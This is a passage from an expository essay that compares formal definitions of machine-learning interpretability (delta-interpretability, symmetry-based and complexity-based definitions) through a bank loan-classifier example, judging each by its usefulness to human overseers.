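Dhurandhar and colleagues require an improvement at the task because otherwise, they argue, anything could count as an explanation of anything else. *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the paper, compares the situation to a parent judging a teacher. The parent cannot see what the child has understood, but can compare the child's marks before and after the lesson. If the marks fall, δ is above 1, and *TIP* calls the teacher "interpretable but bad". But a fall in marks doesn't show that the teacher was interpretable, because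 δ is the same whether the child understood a bad lesson or misunderstood a good one.

The value of δ also depends on the recipient's initial error rate. If a more experienced clerk's error rate fell from 15 per cent to 12 per cent after the same afternoon, δ would be 0.8, although both clerks ended up equally good. A bank that wanted to compare two consultants would therefore have to send them similar clerks.

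The 2017 paper gives a second definition for explanations of a particular complex model. It calls the model δ-interpretable if a procedure exists that extracts information from it and produces the improvement. The 2018 version applies the term to the procedure instead. This seems better, because the existence of a procedure doesn't help a bank until someone finds it.

### The robust version

A clerk might improve on ordinary files and still do badly on unusual ones. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore add a second condition, which uses two samples. One contains ordinary cases, with measured error e_T, and the other contains altered or unfamiliar cases, with measured error e_R. A procedure is (δ, γ)-interpretable if it meets the first condition on the ordinary sample and

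$$e_R\big(M(I)\big) - e_T\big(M(I)\big) \le \gamma \cdot \big(e_R(M) - e_T(M)\big).$$

The gap in error rate between unfamiliar and ordinary cases after the lesson must be at most γ times the gap before it. Suppose the clerk gets 30 per cent of ordinary files and 40 per cent of files from a new city wrong before the lesson, and 12 and 27 per cent wrong after it. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15, so γ is 1.5, even though the clerk has improved on both kinds of file.

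This happened in one of the team's own experiments. They generated points in two classes separated by a curved boundary, which a linear model cannot fit exactly. With help from a more flexible classifier, the linear model's accuracy rose from 76.6 to 78.2 per cent, so δ was 0.931. Flipping a tenth of the labels lowered the original model's accuracy by 5.6 points, to 71.0 per cent, and the improved model's by 6.0 points, to 72.2 per cent, so γ was 1.071.

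A low γ means little by itself. A clerk who got every file wrong in both samples would have no gap between them, and so a γ of 0. Dhurandhar and colleagues also write γ = 0 wherever nobody ran a robustness test, reasoning that the second sample is then the same as the first. Most of the zeros in their results come from these untested cases.

### What the experiments measured

Their main experiment with real data used hundreds of molecules, each described by thousands of chemical features and rated by almost 50 people for how pleasant it smelled. The task was to classify a molecule as pleasant or unpleasant. The recipient was a lasso, a linear model trained to favour using few features, and it got 32 per cent wrong. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, got 24 per cent wrong. The researchers then retrained the lasso, giving each training example more weight the more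 confident the forest was in its label. The lasso's error fell to 26 per cent, for a δ of 0.81.

They showed experts the improved lasso's five most important features. The experts recognised them as describing the molecule's shape and how charge moves within it, and began further studies. δ measures only the lasso's improvement, so it leaves out the experts' response, even though that sounds most like interpretation.

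The same method gave much smaller gains on a FICO data set of home-equity credit applications. The complex model was 73.4 per cent accurate. A decision tree's accuracy rose from 71.1 to 71.6 per cent (δ = 0.98), and a simple probabilistic classifier's rose from 66.9 to 67.8 per cent (δ = 0.97).

On handwritten digits, a network with about 50,000 parameters taught a small recipient better (δ = 0.95) than the most accurate network, which had 1.2 million parameters (δ = 0.98). The large network was almost completely confident about 98 per cent of the examples, so its confidence did little to distinguish hard examples from easy ones. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare it to an exceptional expert who can no longer tell what a student will find difficult. A model's δ can therefore improve when the model becomes less accurate, which is reasonable for a measure of teaching but odd for a measure of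 how well anyone understands the model.

### A clerk who improves without understanding

Suppose a retired officer teaches the loan clerk to read payslips, without mentioning the classifier, and the clerk's error falls from 30 per cent to 12. The course is 0.4-interpretable. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept this, since their general definition explicitly does not require a complex model. Their narrower definition would exclude the course because it requires the information to come from the model, but that is all it requires. A consultant who used the classifier to sort practice files from easy to hard would meet it, even though the clerk would still learn nothing about how the classifier makes decisions. The forest helped the lasso in a similar way.

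The definition allows any measure of error, so one could fix this by counting an error whenever the clerk fails to predict the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is right. But this brings back the definition of interpretability as the ability to predict a model. The main weakness of that definition is that a clerk can predict classifier B on familiar files while believing that it looks at income.

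A worse problem arises when the classifier and the labels share a bias. Imagine 100 files labeled with the bank officers' past decisions, which were based entirely on district. In 80 files, the district and the applicant's finances point to the same decision. The other 20 applicants are like Clarke, the well-paid engineer in an unlisted district, or Doyle, the indebted student in a listed one. Suppose also that finances determine who would repay. At first the clerk judges by finances, making 10 mistakes among the 80 ordinary files and none among the other 20. Then the clerk learns B's list of districts and follows it in all but 12 files, all of them ordinary.

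| Files wrong out of 100 | Before the lesson | After the lesson | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the officers' past decisions | 30 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Judged by who would repay | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |

The lesson looks excellent when measured against the bank's labels, but it has made the clerk three times worse at lending. The robust version of the definition would reveal this only if someone had a second sample with better labels.

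Even with good labels, a clerk can get better at the task without getting better at telling a good model from a bad one. Classifiers A and B give the same answers on the bank's 1,000 test applications and classify 900 of them correctly. A clerk who starts with a 30 per cent error rate and adopts either classifier's rule will get 10 per cent of such files wrong, so δ is one third in both cases. The bank could get different scores for the two lessons only if it had files like Clarke's and Doyle's with known outcomes, and it could use those files to test A and B directly.

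Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a neural network that distinguished malicious software from ordinary programs with excellent accuracy. People later found that it relied mainly on the grammar of code comments, because malware writers leave poor comments or none. Dhurandhar and colleagues present this as a great example of interpretation, since it yields a simple rule that a person can use. An analyst who learned the rule would probably catch more malware, so δ would be low. But anyone overseeing the network should be alarmed, because malware writers can start writing good comments. Under the definition, the lesson scores the same whether or not the analyst realises this.

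Conversely, a risk committee that learns B looks only at districts has enough reason to reject B, but its members may be no better at assessing loans than before. If so, the explanation has a δ of 1, which means it didn't improve their assessments.

### Matching a person's steps

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, also use the term δ-interpretable, but for them δ is a distance. They treat the person and the model as two information-processing systems. If the person's output for input x is h(x) and the model's is f(x), the model is δ-interpretable to the person on that input when

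$$\mathrm{dist}\big(h(x), f(x)\big) < \delta.$$

The share of inputs for which this holds is the degree of interpretability, u. By this standard, two systems understand each other if they agree. An officer who judges by finances, as A does, and has never heard of B will agree with B on every applicant except those like Clarke and Doyle. If those make up three in ten, B is interpretable to the officer with degree 0.7. An officer who knows exactly why B declines Clarke, but thinks the decision is wrong, counts as failing to understand B on that input. This is a poor definition for an overseer, whose job includes disagreeing with the model.

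Pan and Zhang's second definition is better. It applies when one can observe the intermediate steps, and it requires each of the model's steps to match a step in the person's reasoning, in the same order. The person's reasoning may include steps that the model lacks. Under this definition, B would fail for an officer who never considers districts, even on files where B and the officer agree.

However, nobody can write down the person's steps, as Pan and Zhang acknowledge. Someone may recognise a handwritten 4 as two strokes, as a stroke and a plus sign, or at a glance without any conscious steps. In practice, Pan and Zhang show a user what each neuron of a network responds to, keep the neurons the user finds meaningful, and retrain the others until as many as possible are meaningful. On handwritten digits, the resulting network was 98.4 per cent accurate, the same as an ordinary one. It was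 also somewhat more resistant to small changes designed to fool it. Under the mildest such attack, it was 79.1 per cent accurate, compared with 71.2 per cent for the ordinary network. These properties are useful, but they don't establish that anyone could follow how the network combines its neurons into a decision.

### Four symmetries

Barbiero and a team of computer scientists and philosophers start from the complaint that existing definitions don't tell a designer what to build. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to define interpretability by symmetries. A symmetry is a property that survives some transformation, as the shape of a circle survives rotation. Here the most important transformation is translation from the model's terms into a person's. They propose that a model is interpretable for a given person if it has all four of these:

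- *Inference equivariance*: the person can correctly predict the model's outputs by simulating how it decides.
- *Information invariance*: the model keeps only the information in the input that its output needs.
- *Concept-closure invariance*: the model's variables correspond to concepts the person has, and keep their meaning in translation.
- *Structural invariance*: the model belongs to a class of models the person can reason about.

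To illustrate inference equivariance, suppose a classifier has two binary inputs, V1 and V2, and a binary output, Y. The translation, which Barbiero and colleagues write as τ, maps V1 = 1 to "income exceeds debt payments by £30,000", V2 = 1 to "district listed", and Y = 1 to "approve". This classifier is B in different notation. One officer thinks it decides by district, and another thinks it decides by finances.

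| Applicant | V1 | V2 | Y | Y translated | First officer predicts | Second officer predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve | approve |
| Clarke | 1 | 0 | 0 | decline | decline | approve |
| Doyle | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve | decline |
| Baker | 0 | 0 | 0 | decline | decline | decline |

There are two ways to get from Clarke's raw inputs to a decision in plain English. One can run the classifier and translate its output, or translate the inputs and ask the officer to predict. For the first officer, they look like this:

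$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
(V_1, V_2) = (1, 0) & \xrightarrow{\;\text{classifier}\;} & Y = 0 \\
\downarrow{\scriptstyle\tau} & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle\tau} \\
\text{(good finances, unlisted)} & \xrightarrow{\;\text{officer}\;} & \text{decline}
\end{array}
$$

Both routes end at "decline". Mathematicians say the diagram commutes when the two routes agree for every possible input. It commutes for the first officer's idea of the classifier but not for the second officer's, because there the routes disagree on Clarke and Doyle.

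B has inference equivariance for both officers, although it may seem interpretable only to the first. The formal definition requires only that a suitable mental model exist among those the person could hold, and the second officer could believe that B goes by district but does not. Because the definition describes what a person could come to understand, an overseer who relied on it would still need to check what the committee actually believes.

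### Why prediction is not enough

Barbiero and colleagues call the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)" and give three reasons, each of which leads to one of the other symmetries.

Checking the diagram means checking every possible input, and this quickly becomes impossible. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 40 trillion years. Information invariance is meant to shrink the task. It requires a much smaller summary Z of the input X such that, once Z is known, the rest of X provides no further information about the output:

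$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = 0.$$

An application form with 40 yes-or-no questions can be filled in about 1.1 trillion ways. If B uses only one of the answers, two rows are enough to check B, but knowing that B ignores the other answers requires knowing how it treats all 1.1 trillion combinations. Someone who can read B's rule can confirm this immediately, whereas someone who can only send B queries would still have to test every combination.

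A translation can also be wrong even though the diagram commutes. Suppose a developer wrongly tells the officers that V2 = 1 means "good credit history". An officer who believes that B approves people with a good credit history, and who is given V2's value under that name, will still predict every decision. Concept closure rules this out. It treats a concept as a word together with the set of things the word applies to, and a sound translation must preserve that set. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because the two words apply to the same objects. If Clarke has a spotless credit history but V2 = 0, "good credit history" is the wrong translation of V2. This requirement is very valuable for oversight because it prevents developers from disguising a forbidden feature with a respectable name.

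The third reason is that a person can predict a model's outputs correctly without knowing how the model produces them. Barbiero and colleagues want the person to know what sort of model it is, for example that its score can only rise with income. Structural invariance therefore requires the model to share such properties with the models the person can hold in mind. In their example, a classifier tends to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and a student can reason only about weighted sums. To reproduce the pattern, the student would need a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that is positive for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No such score exists, because the first two scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the other two. A researcher who can also reason about sums that bend at a threshold can represent the rule, so the classifier is interpretable for the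 researcher but not for the student.

This makes the reader's role precise but doesn't fully provide knowledge of how the model works. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model as a function from inputs to probabilities, and properties such as linearity belong to the function. If the four symmetries are taken literally, classifier A and an unreadable network that computes the same function would therefore be equally interpretable.

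B passes all four tests for an ordinary loan officer. It is easy to predict, its output depends only on the district, "listed district" has a plain meaning, and the rule is simple. Information invariance does not exclude features that are irrelevant to a good decision, because the formula concerns what the model's output depends on. This is not a fault in the definition, since B is readable, but the officer must judge that a lender should not decide this way.

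### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same people, turns the symmetries into computable quantities. It starts from a user with a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how far each word applies to a thing, and a limited capacity for calculation. It replaces the four symmetries with three, and treats predicting the output as one of several things a user might want to do with an interpretable model rather than as a symmetry.

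The first symmetry concerns the order in which the person ranks things. If an officer considers Clarke more financially stable than Baker, the model's internal score for "financially stable" must put them in the same order, though the exact numbers don't matter. The second requires that any change to the input that leaves all the shared concepts unchanged also leave the output unchanged. The researchers measure violations of it on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing the small changes in the input that would alter the output with those that would alter some concept. The third restricts how the model may combine the concepts. For a person who can handle only linear formulas, the test is that the output at c must equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side:

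$$f(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(c+t) + f(c-t)\big).$$

The formula f(c) = c passes, while f(c) = c² fails, because the average comes out too high by t².

The first symmetry is a reason to be careful with test scores. The team trained one network to match a set of concept scores as closely as possible and built another to preserve their order. The network trained to match the scores had the smaller average error but put more pairs in the wrong order. The team also asked three existing image-and-text models to compare pictures of a digit in increasingly strong shades of red. The models often got the order wrong, and two of them could give a different answer when the pictures swapped sides.

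The second symmetry gives a way to test explanations. When the language model Qwen2.5 wrote out its reasoning along with its answers, violations were above 0.8, so most of what drove the answers was not in the written reasoning. For Steerling-8B, a language model designed to use about 33,000 labelled concepts, violations were below 0.1 when the researchers counted only its 500 most active concepts. They acknowledge that 500 is still too many for a person to inspect, but forcing the model to use only 16 made it perform worse.

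The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. The evidence comes from small language models, which are classifiers in the sense that they choose the next word from a fixed list. A model that could use only its concepts predicted text far worse than an ordinary one. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the actual next word a lower probability, was more than ten times as high. Adding a second component that could use anything in the input closed most of the gap. The team designed this component so that it could not interfere with the interpretable one. Switching it off recovers the interpretable model, but the predictions then become about as bad as before. The interpretable part therefore gives an overseer an accurate account of a model that performs much worse than the one in use.

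### What each definition assumes about people

All these definitions mention a person, and each needs certain facts about that person before anyone can apply it.

| | What one must know about the person | What anyone has measured on people |
|---|---|---|
| Dhurandhar and colleagues | Error before and after, and the class of rules the person could use | One engineer's results, and 47 students' scores after an explanation |
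| Pan and Zhang | The person's steps on each input | A user's judgement of which neurons are meaningful |
| Barbiero and colleagues, four symmetries | The models the person can hold in mind, and a sound translation into the person's terms | Nothing |
| Barbiero and colleagues, Standard Interpretable Model | How the person ranks things by each concept, and which formulas the person can handle | Nothing |

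Delta-interpretability requires the least, because its errors can be measured by testing the loan clerk twice. The class of rules is harder to specify. It is obvious for a linear model, but nobody knows every rule a clerk could use, and if the class includes anything a person could think of, the requirement to stay inside it excludes nothing. The requirement has been applied flexibly even to programs. For example, Dhurandhar and colleagues count a procedure that added 19 variables to a linear model of medical costs as interpretable, on the grounds that experts could still absorb the result.

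Dhurandhar and colleagues have little evidence from people. One result comes from a single semiconductor engineer, whom they showed a list of at most four rules learned from factory data. The engineer noticed a problem with some gas flows and fixed it, and the share of wafers within specification rose from 80 to 81 per cent, which gives a δ of 0.95. The 47 students come from another team's experiment, in which they used rules to answer ten true-or-false questions about diagnoses. They got 97 per cent right with one format and 82 per cent with another, for δ values of 0.06 and 0.36. But Dhurandhar and colleagues assumed that the students would have scored 50 per cent without the rules, so only the "after" half of the definition was measured. They also list a third result under human recipients, with a δ of 0.4, but it compares how closely two decision trees match a random forest.

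The symmetries need much more. Barbiero and colleagues say they take the properties of the person's mental models as given. Many of the people in Slack and colleagues' experiment could not foresee how a small logistic regression would respond to one changed number, which casts doubt on the claim that a student can reason about linear models. The experiment that tested the order of concept scores used random numbers as the "human" scores.

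Barbiero and colleagues reply that once one has fixed the assumptions about the user, one can determine mathematically, without a user study, whether a model meets them. That is correct, but an overseer also needs the assumptions to be true of the people on the committee. They agree that checking this calls for studies with users, and say that such studies could "in principle" refute claims about what people can predict, but they report none.

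Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition leaves the task open, so the task could be oversight itself, which would be a better use of the definition than any so far. A bank could give its risk committee 20 classifiers, some of them known to be faulty, and count how many the committee wrongly accepts or rejects, first without explanations and then, on a comparable set, with them. If the errors fell from 8 to 2, δ would be 0.25, and it would measure how much the explanations improve the committee's decisions, which the bank needs to know.

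## Definitions by how hard a model is to question

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure interpretability by how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model's decision, such as what an applicant would have to change to get a loan. If answering the question takes less computation for decision trees than for neural networks, decision trees count as more interpretable with respect to that question. The definition doesn't refer to the person interpreting the model. They wanted to know whether common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, have a mathematical counterpart.

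### Measuring difficulty

Timing a program would reveal as much about the computer as about the model. Complexity theory instead studies how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, which here is mainly the size of the model. It sorts problems into classes:

- *P* (polynomial time) contains the problems that a program can always solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
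- *NP* contains yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check a proof of "yes". For example, one can prove that three changes would reverse a refusal by naming them and running the model on the altered application.
- *coNP* contains questions for which a program can quickly check a proof of "no". One can prove that income alone doesn't settle a decision by producing two applicants with the same income and different results.
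- *Σ₂ᵖ* contains questions that would be in NP if the program could get the answer to any NP question in a single step.
- *#P* contains counting problems, such as how many different sets of three changes would reverse the refusal.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers believe that the complete problems for NP and coNP are harder than any problem in P, that those for Σ₂ᵖ are harder still, and that those for #P are the hardest of these. But nobody has proved even that P and NP differ.

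Let Q(C) be the problem of answering question Q for the models in class C. Then C₁ is strictly more c-interpretable than C₂ (the c is for complexity) if there are complexity classes K₁ and K₂ such that

$$Q(C_1) \in K_1, \qquad Q(C_2) \text{ is hard for } K_2, \qquad K_1 \subsetneq K_2.$$

The definition assumes that the questioner has the whole model. It measures difficulty by the number of computation steps rather than the number of inputs an outside auditor would have to try.

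### Three questions about one loan

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has an income, has debt and has a guarantor. It approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has an income and no debt. Evans has an income, no debt and no guarantor, so the lender approves the loan. Barceló and colleagues study three main questions about decisions like this one.

*Minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs one must change to reverse the answer. For Evans it is one, since either losing the income or going into debt would be enough.

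A *minimum sufficient reason* is the smallest set of inputs that settles the answer whatever the others are. For Evans, the set is income and no debt, because together they guarantee approval with or without a guarantor, and no single fact about Evans does.

*Count completions* fixes some of the inputs and asks how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval. If we fix only Evans's income, the answer is three out of four:

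| Income (fixed) | Debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

If Evans also has a guarantor, reversing the approval would take two changes, but the smallest sufficient reason shrinks to one fact, the guarantor. Income and no debt together are still a sufficient reason, and neither can be dropped. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that a single decision can have a very large number of such reasons.

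Anyone can answer all three questions for a model with three inputs by listing the eight possible applicants. With hundreds of inputs, the list would be far too long, so a program has to use the form of the model.

### Why trees and linear models change places

Barceló and colleagues compared three classes of model. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches may merge, and no path tests the same input twice. A perceptron is a linear model that outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and a multilayer perceptron is a neural network with hidden layers. The table gives their results, including those for a fourth question, whether a proposed set of inputs is a sufficient reason.

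| | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks rank last on every question, although they tie with perceptrons on counting. A program can still approximate the count for a perceptron as closely as one likes in polynomial time, which is impossible for multilayer networks under standard assumptions. This ranking agrees with the common belief about networks. Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons rank higher overall, because perceptrons do better on sufficient reasons and diagrams do better on counting.

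The lender's rule shows why, since one can write it in either form. As a perceptron, it approves anyone for whom

$$\text{income} - \text{debt} + 2 \times \text{guarantor} \ge 1.$$

Each input contributes separately to the total, so a program can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it fixes the strongest input, then the next, until even the worst possible values of the rest would not change the decision. For Evans, who has no guarantor, income and the absence of debt are equally strong. Fixing income alone leaves a worst case of 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which is too low, but fixing both leaves a worst case of 1. The same ranking gives the minimum change. It does not help with counting, because the program must find how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which here means counting the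 selections of items that stay within a weight limit.

When the rule is written as a tree, the first question is whether the applicant has a guarantor, and the applicant is approved if so. Otherwise, the next question is about income, and then debt. To count completions with income fixed, a program works up from the bottom. One of the two answers to the debt question leads to approval, so the share of completions approved there is ½. The answer to the income question is fixed, so the share there is also ½. At the guarantor question, the share is the average of 1 and ½, which is ¾. The program needs to visit each question only once, however large the tree is. But the importance of an input now depends on which path the applicant takes, so there is no single ranking to follow. A program can check any one set of inputs quickly, but it may have to try an enormous number of sets. With a multilayer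 network, even checking one set is hard.

These classes are too coarse to separate shallow networks from deep ones, since the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Using finer classes, Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 with respect to minimum change. The proof applies to networks whose weights have limited precision, and it assumes that the finer classes are distinct. It does not show which are more interpretable, networks with 6 layers or networks with 12.

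Whether a tree or a linear model is more interpretable therefore depends on what the overseer wants to ask of it. Later work has added many more questions and models. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), an overview of part of this work, finds that the difficulty varies greatly and is unknown in many cases.

### One decision or every decision

The questions above are local, meaning they concern one applicant. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) also studied global versions in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the model's answer for every possible applicant. For the lender's rule, it contains all three facts, because each one changes the answer for some applicant. For classifier B, which approves people from listed districts, it contains only the district, and a committee deciding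 whether to reject B would want to know that.

| Finding the smallest sufficient reason | For one decision | For all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptrons | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and networks, the global question is surprisingly easier than the question about a single decision, because a model has only one irreducible global sufficient reason, meaning one from which no input can be dropped. A program can start with all the inputs, discard any it can do without, and reach the same set whatever order it discards them in. A single decision with n inputs may have roughly 2ⁿ/√n irreducible reasons, and the program must find the smallest. To check a global reason for a tree, the program compares pairs of endpoints that give opposite answers and makes sure that their paths disagree about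 at least one input in the set. A tree with 10,000 endpoints has at most 25 million such pairs, which a computer can check easily.

Perceptrons lose their advantage because the ranking of inputs depends on the applicant. To check whether an input with a small weight ever matters, a program must determine whether some combination of the other inputs brings the total close enough to the threshold for this input to tip it. A lender who wants to prove that a linear model never uses a forbidden feature therefore faces a coNP-complete problem, unless the feature's weight is zero.

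A global sufficient reason must include a feature that affects one applicant in a million, so it may include nearly everything. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax the requirement. They look for a set of features S that settles the answer with an average probability of at least δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\Pr_{z}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

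Here x and z are two applicants drawn from the same population who agree on the features in S. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, knowing only whether someone has a guarantor gives an average of 0.81 for the lender's rule, so the guarantor alone is enough when δ is 0.8.

The average never falls when one adds a feature, so a program can again start with all the features and discard them one at a time. This doesn't work for single decisions, because adding a feature can lower the probability. The lender approves five of the eight kinds of applicant but only one of the four without a guarantor, so adding the fact that Evans has no guarantor lowers the probability of Evans's result from 0.625 to 0.25. Bassan and colleagues prove that a program can find an irreducible global set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if the program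 averages over a fixed collection of data. Finding an irreducible set for a single decision by a neural network stays hard even with a fixed collection.

That condition is a serious weakness for an overseer. The calculation uses only the model's answers on the collected data, so if the bank used its 1,000 test applications, on which classifiers A and B agree, both classifiers would get the same explanation.

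### Realistic applicants

A sufficient reason normally has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a second model that detects which inputs are realistic, and requires the reason to hold only for those. Suppose the lender's website turns away anyone who has debt but no guarantor. Then income alone is a sufficient reason for approving Evans, because the only people with an income who would be declined are those with debt and no guarantor, and they can no longer apply.

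The answers get shorter, but finding them can become much harder. When the detector is a neural network, finding the minimum change for a decision tree goes from P to NP-complete, counting completions goes from P to #P-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient reason goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Each problem is then in the same complexity class for the unchanged tree as for a neural network.

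If the detector is itself a decision tree, a program can merge the two trees into one, and the difficulty stays in the same class. Two perceptrons can't be merged this way, and finding the minimum change becomes NP-complete. Their thresholds can force a weighted sum to equal an exact total by limiting it from above and below, and finding inputs that reach an exact total is known to be hard. The belief that linear models are easy to explain therefore depends partly on allowing explanations that involve impossible applicants.

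### Additive models

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1(x_1) + \dots + \beta_k f_k(x_k).$$

An additive model applies a separate function fᵢ to each input feature, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold to classify. These components may be smooth curves, small neural networks or collections of decision trees. Many researchers regard such models as interpretable because a lender, for example, could plot the curve for income and see how many points each salary earns. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that both the type of component and the type of input affect how hard these classifiers are to question.

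| Inputs | Components | Smallest sufficient reason | Minimum change | Count completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of values | Any | P | P | #P-complete |
| A wide range, or continuous | Smooth curves | P | P | #P-complete |
| A wide range, or continuous | Neural networks or tree ensembles | coNP-hard | NP-complete | #P-complete |

To rank the features as it would for a perceptron, a program needs the highest and lowest number of points each component can give. If income comes in ten bands, the program can try all ten. If income can be any number, the program can calculate the extremes when the component is a smooth curve, but finding them is hard when the component is a neural network, even one with a single input. The researchers therefore suggest sorting inputs into bands, which many builders of these models already do. Rounding the weights can also make counting practical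 when inputs come from a short list.

They found another difference when computing Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features according to the average difference each one makes. With smooth curves, or with inputs from a short list, these values can be computed in polynomial time for the total score. Once a threshold turns the score into "approve" or "decline", computing them is #P-complete. So a lender can easily work out how much income contributed to an applicant's score, but it can be much harder to work out how much income contributed to the refusal, which is probably what the applicant wants to know.

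### Is a model that is easy to question interpretable?

A lookup table can list every possible applicant next to the lender's decision. For n yes-or-no inputs, it has N = 2ⁿ rows. A program can find the minimum change or count completions by reading through the rows. It can find the smallest sufficient reason by testing each of the 2ⁿ sets of inputs against every row, which takes about N² steps. All three questions are therefore in P, so under the definition lookup tables are more interpretable than trees for sufficient reasons and more interpretable than perceptrons for counting, even though nobody could read the trillion rows needed for 40 inputs.

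A defender of the definition can reply that the table does well only because complexity theory measures effort relative to the size of the model. At a billion steps a second, N² steps would take about 38 million years for the 40-input table, so the defender can propose comparing models of similar size or setting a limit on size. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) treats interpretability as decreasing with model size, but it acknowledges that the limit may be a matter of opinion, since some people would accept a tree 15 levels deep and others would stop at 10. Choosing a limit therefore requires facts about readers, which the definition had avoided using.

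A better reply is that people need to read only the answer. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) shows that even the path through a decision tree may not be a concise explanation. If the lender's tree tested income first, an applicant with a guarantor but no income would pass through two tests, although the guarantor alone determines the result. A program that computes the smallest sufficient reason would leave out the income. The definition is therefore a reasonable account of how well a computer can explain a model on request, which is different from whether a person can inspect the model.

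Another objection is that these results concern the worst cases in a whole class. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examined nine questions, including whether a rise in income could ever turn an approval into a refusal. All nine are tractable for decision trees. None is tractable for neural networks, for lists of if-then rules, or for formulas that join several "and" conditions with "or". The lender's rule is a formula of that last kind, so its class does as badly as neural networks, even though anyone can follow the rule and answer all nine questions by listing eight applicants. Some questions are hard for decision trees too. An approval is stable if no single change would reverse it, and *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) found that a simple question built on stability is intractable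 even for decision trees.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) answers the same complaint about complexity theory in general. It notes that researchers have also studied typical cases at length, and that a few problems are as hard on random inputs as on the worst ones. But it was not known whether any NP-complete problem is, so the reply gives little support to the results about explanations.

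Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, give a more useful answer by looking for methods that become slow only when a particular quantity, such as the size of the explanation or the number of rules, is large. If k is the size of the explanation and n the size of the model, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps takes about a billion when k is 10 and n is a million, whereas one that takes nᵏ steps takes 10⁶⁰. Some hard questions become manageable in this way, but for sets and lists of rules, finding the changes that would reverse a decision seems to stay hard even if only a few changes are needed. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) translates questions about trees into logical formulas that existing solver programs can work on.

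Proofs that a question is easy to answer are more useful to an overseer than proofs that it is hard. A proof that a question is in P gives a polynomial-time method for every model in the class, including the one under review. A proof of hardness means only that no known method is fast on all of them, so the question may still be easy for the bank's own model. The bank can run a solver on its model and see whether it finishes. Audemard and colleagues agree that experiments are needed to show how hard their nine questions are in practice.

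Finally, a program may instantly produce an answer that means nothing to the person who receives it. Barceló and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. They present their work as a comparison between a formal notion and common beliefs about a subjective one. Bassan, Huang and Katz offer some evidence that the two are connected, citing earlier studies in which explanations of this kind helped people predict a model better than lists of feature weights did. Short answers also suit people's limited memory and attention. But neither point helps if the inputs are meaningless. If a rule depends only on an unexplained input such as V12, a program can instantly report V12 as a sufficient reason for any refusal. No reason could be shorter, but the loan officer would learn nothing from it.

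## Rejecting a whole classifier because of its explanation

Suppose the bank's risk committee asks for an explanation of classifier B, learns that it decides by district, and refuses to use it. For this to be a reliable way of overseeing classifiers, four things must be true:

1. The explanation is faithful, so it reports what the classifier in fact relies on.
2. The explanation exposes the fault, if there is one.
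3. The overseer recognises the fault as a fault.
4. The overseer then rejects bad classifiers and keeps good ones.

If each step succeeded for 80 per cent of the faulty classifiers that reached it, the committee would reject only 41 per cent of all faulty classifiers. The committee must also keep the good ones, since it could catch every faulty classifier by rejecting all classifiers.

### The husky and wolf classifier

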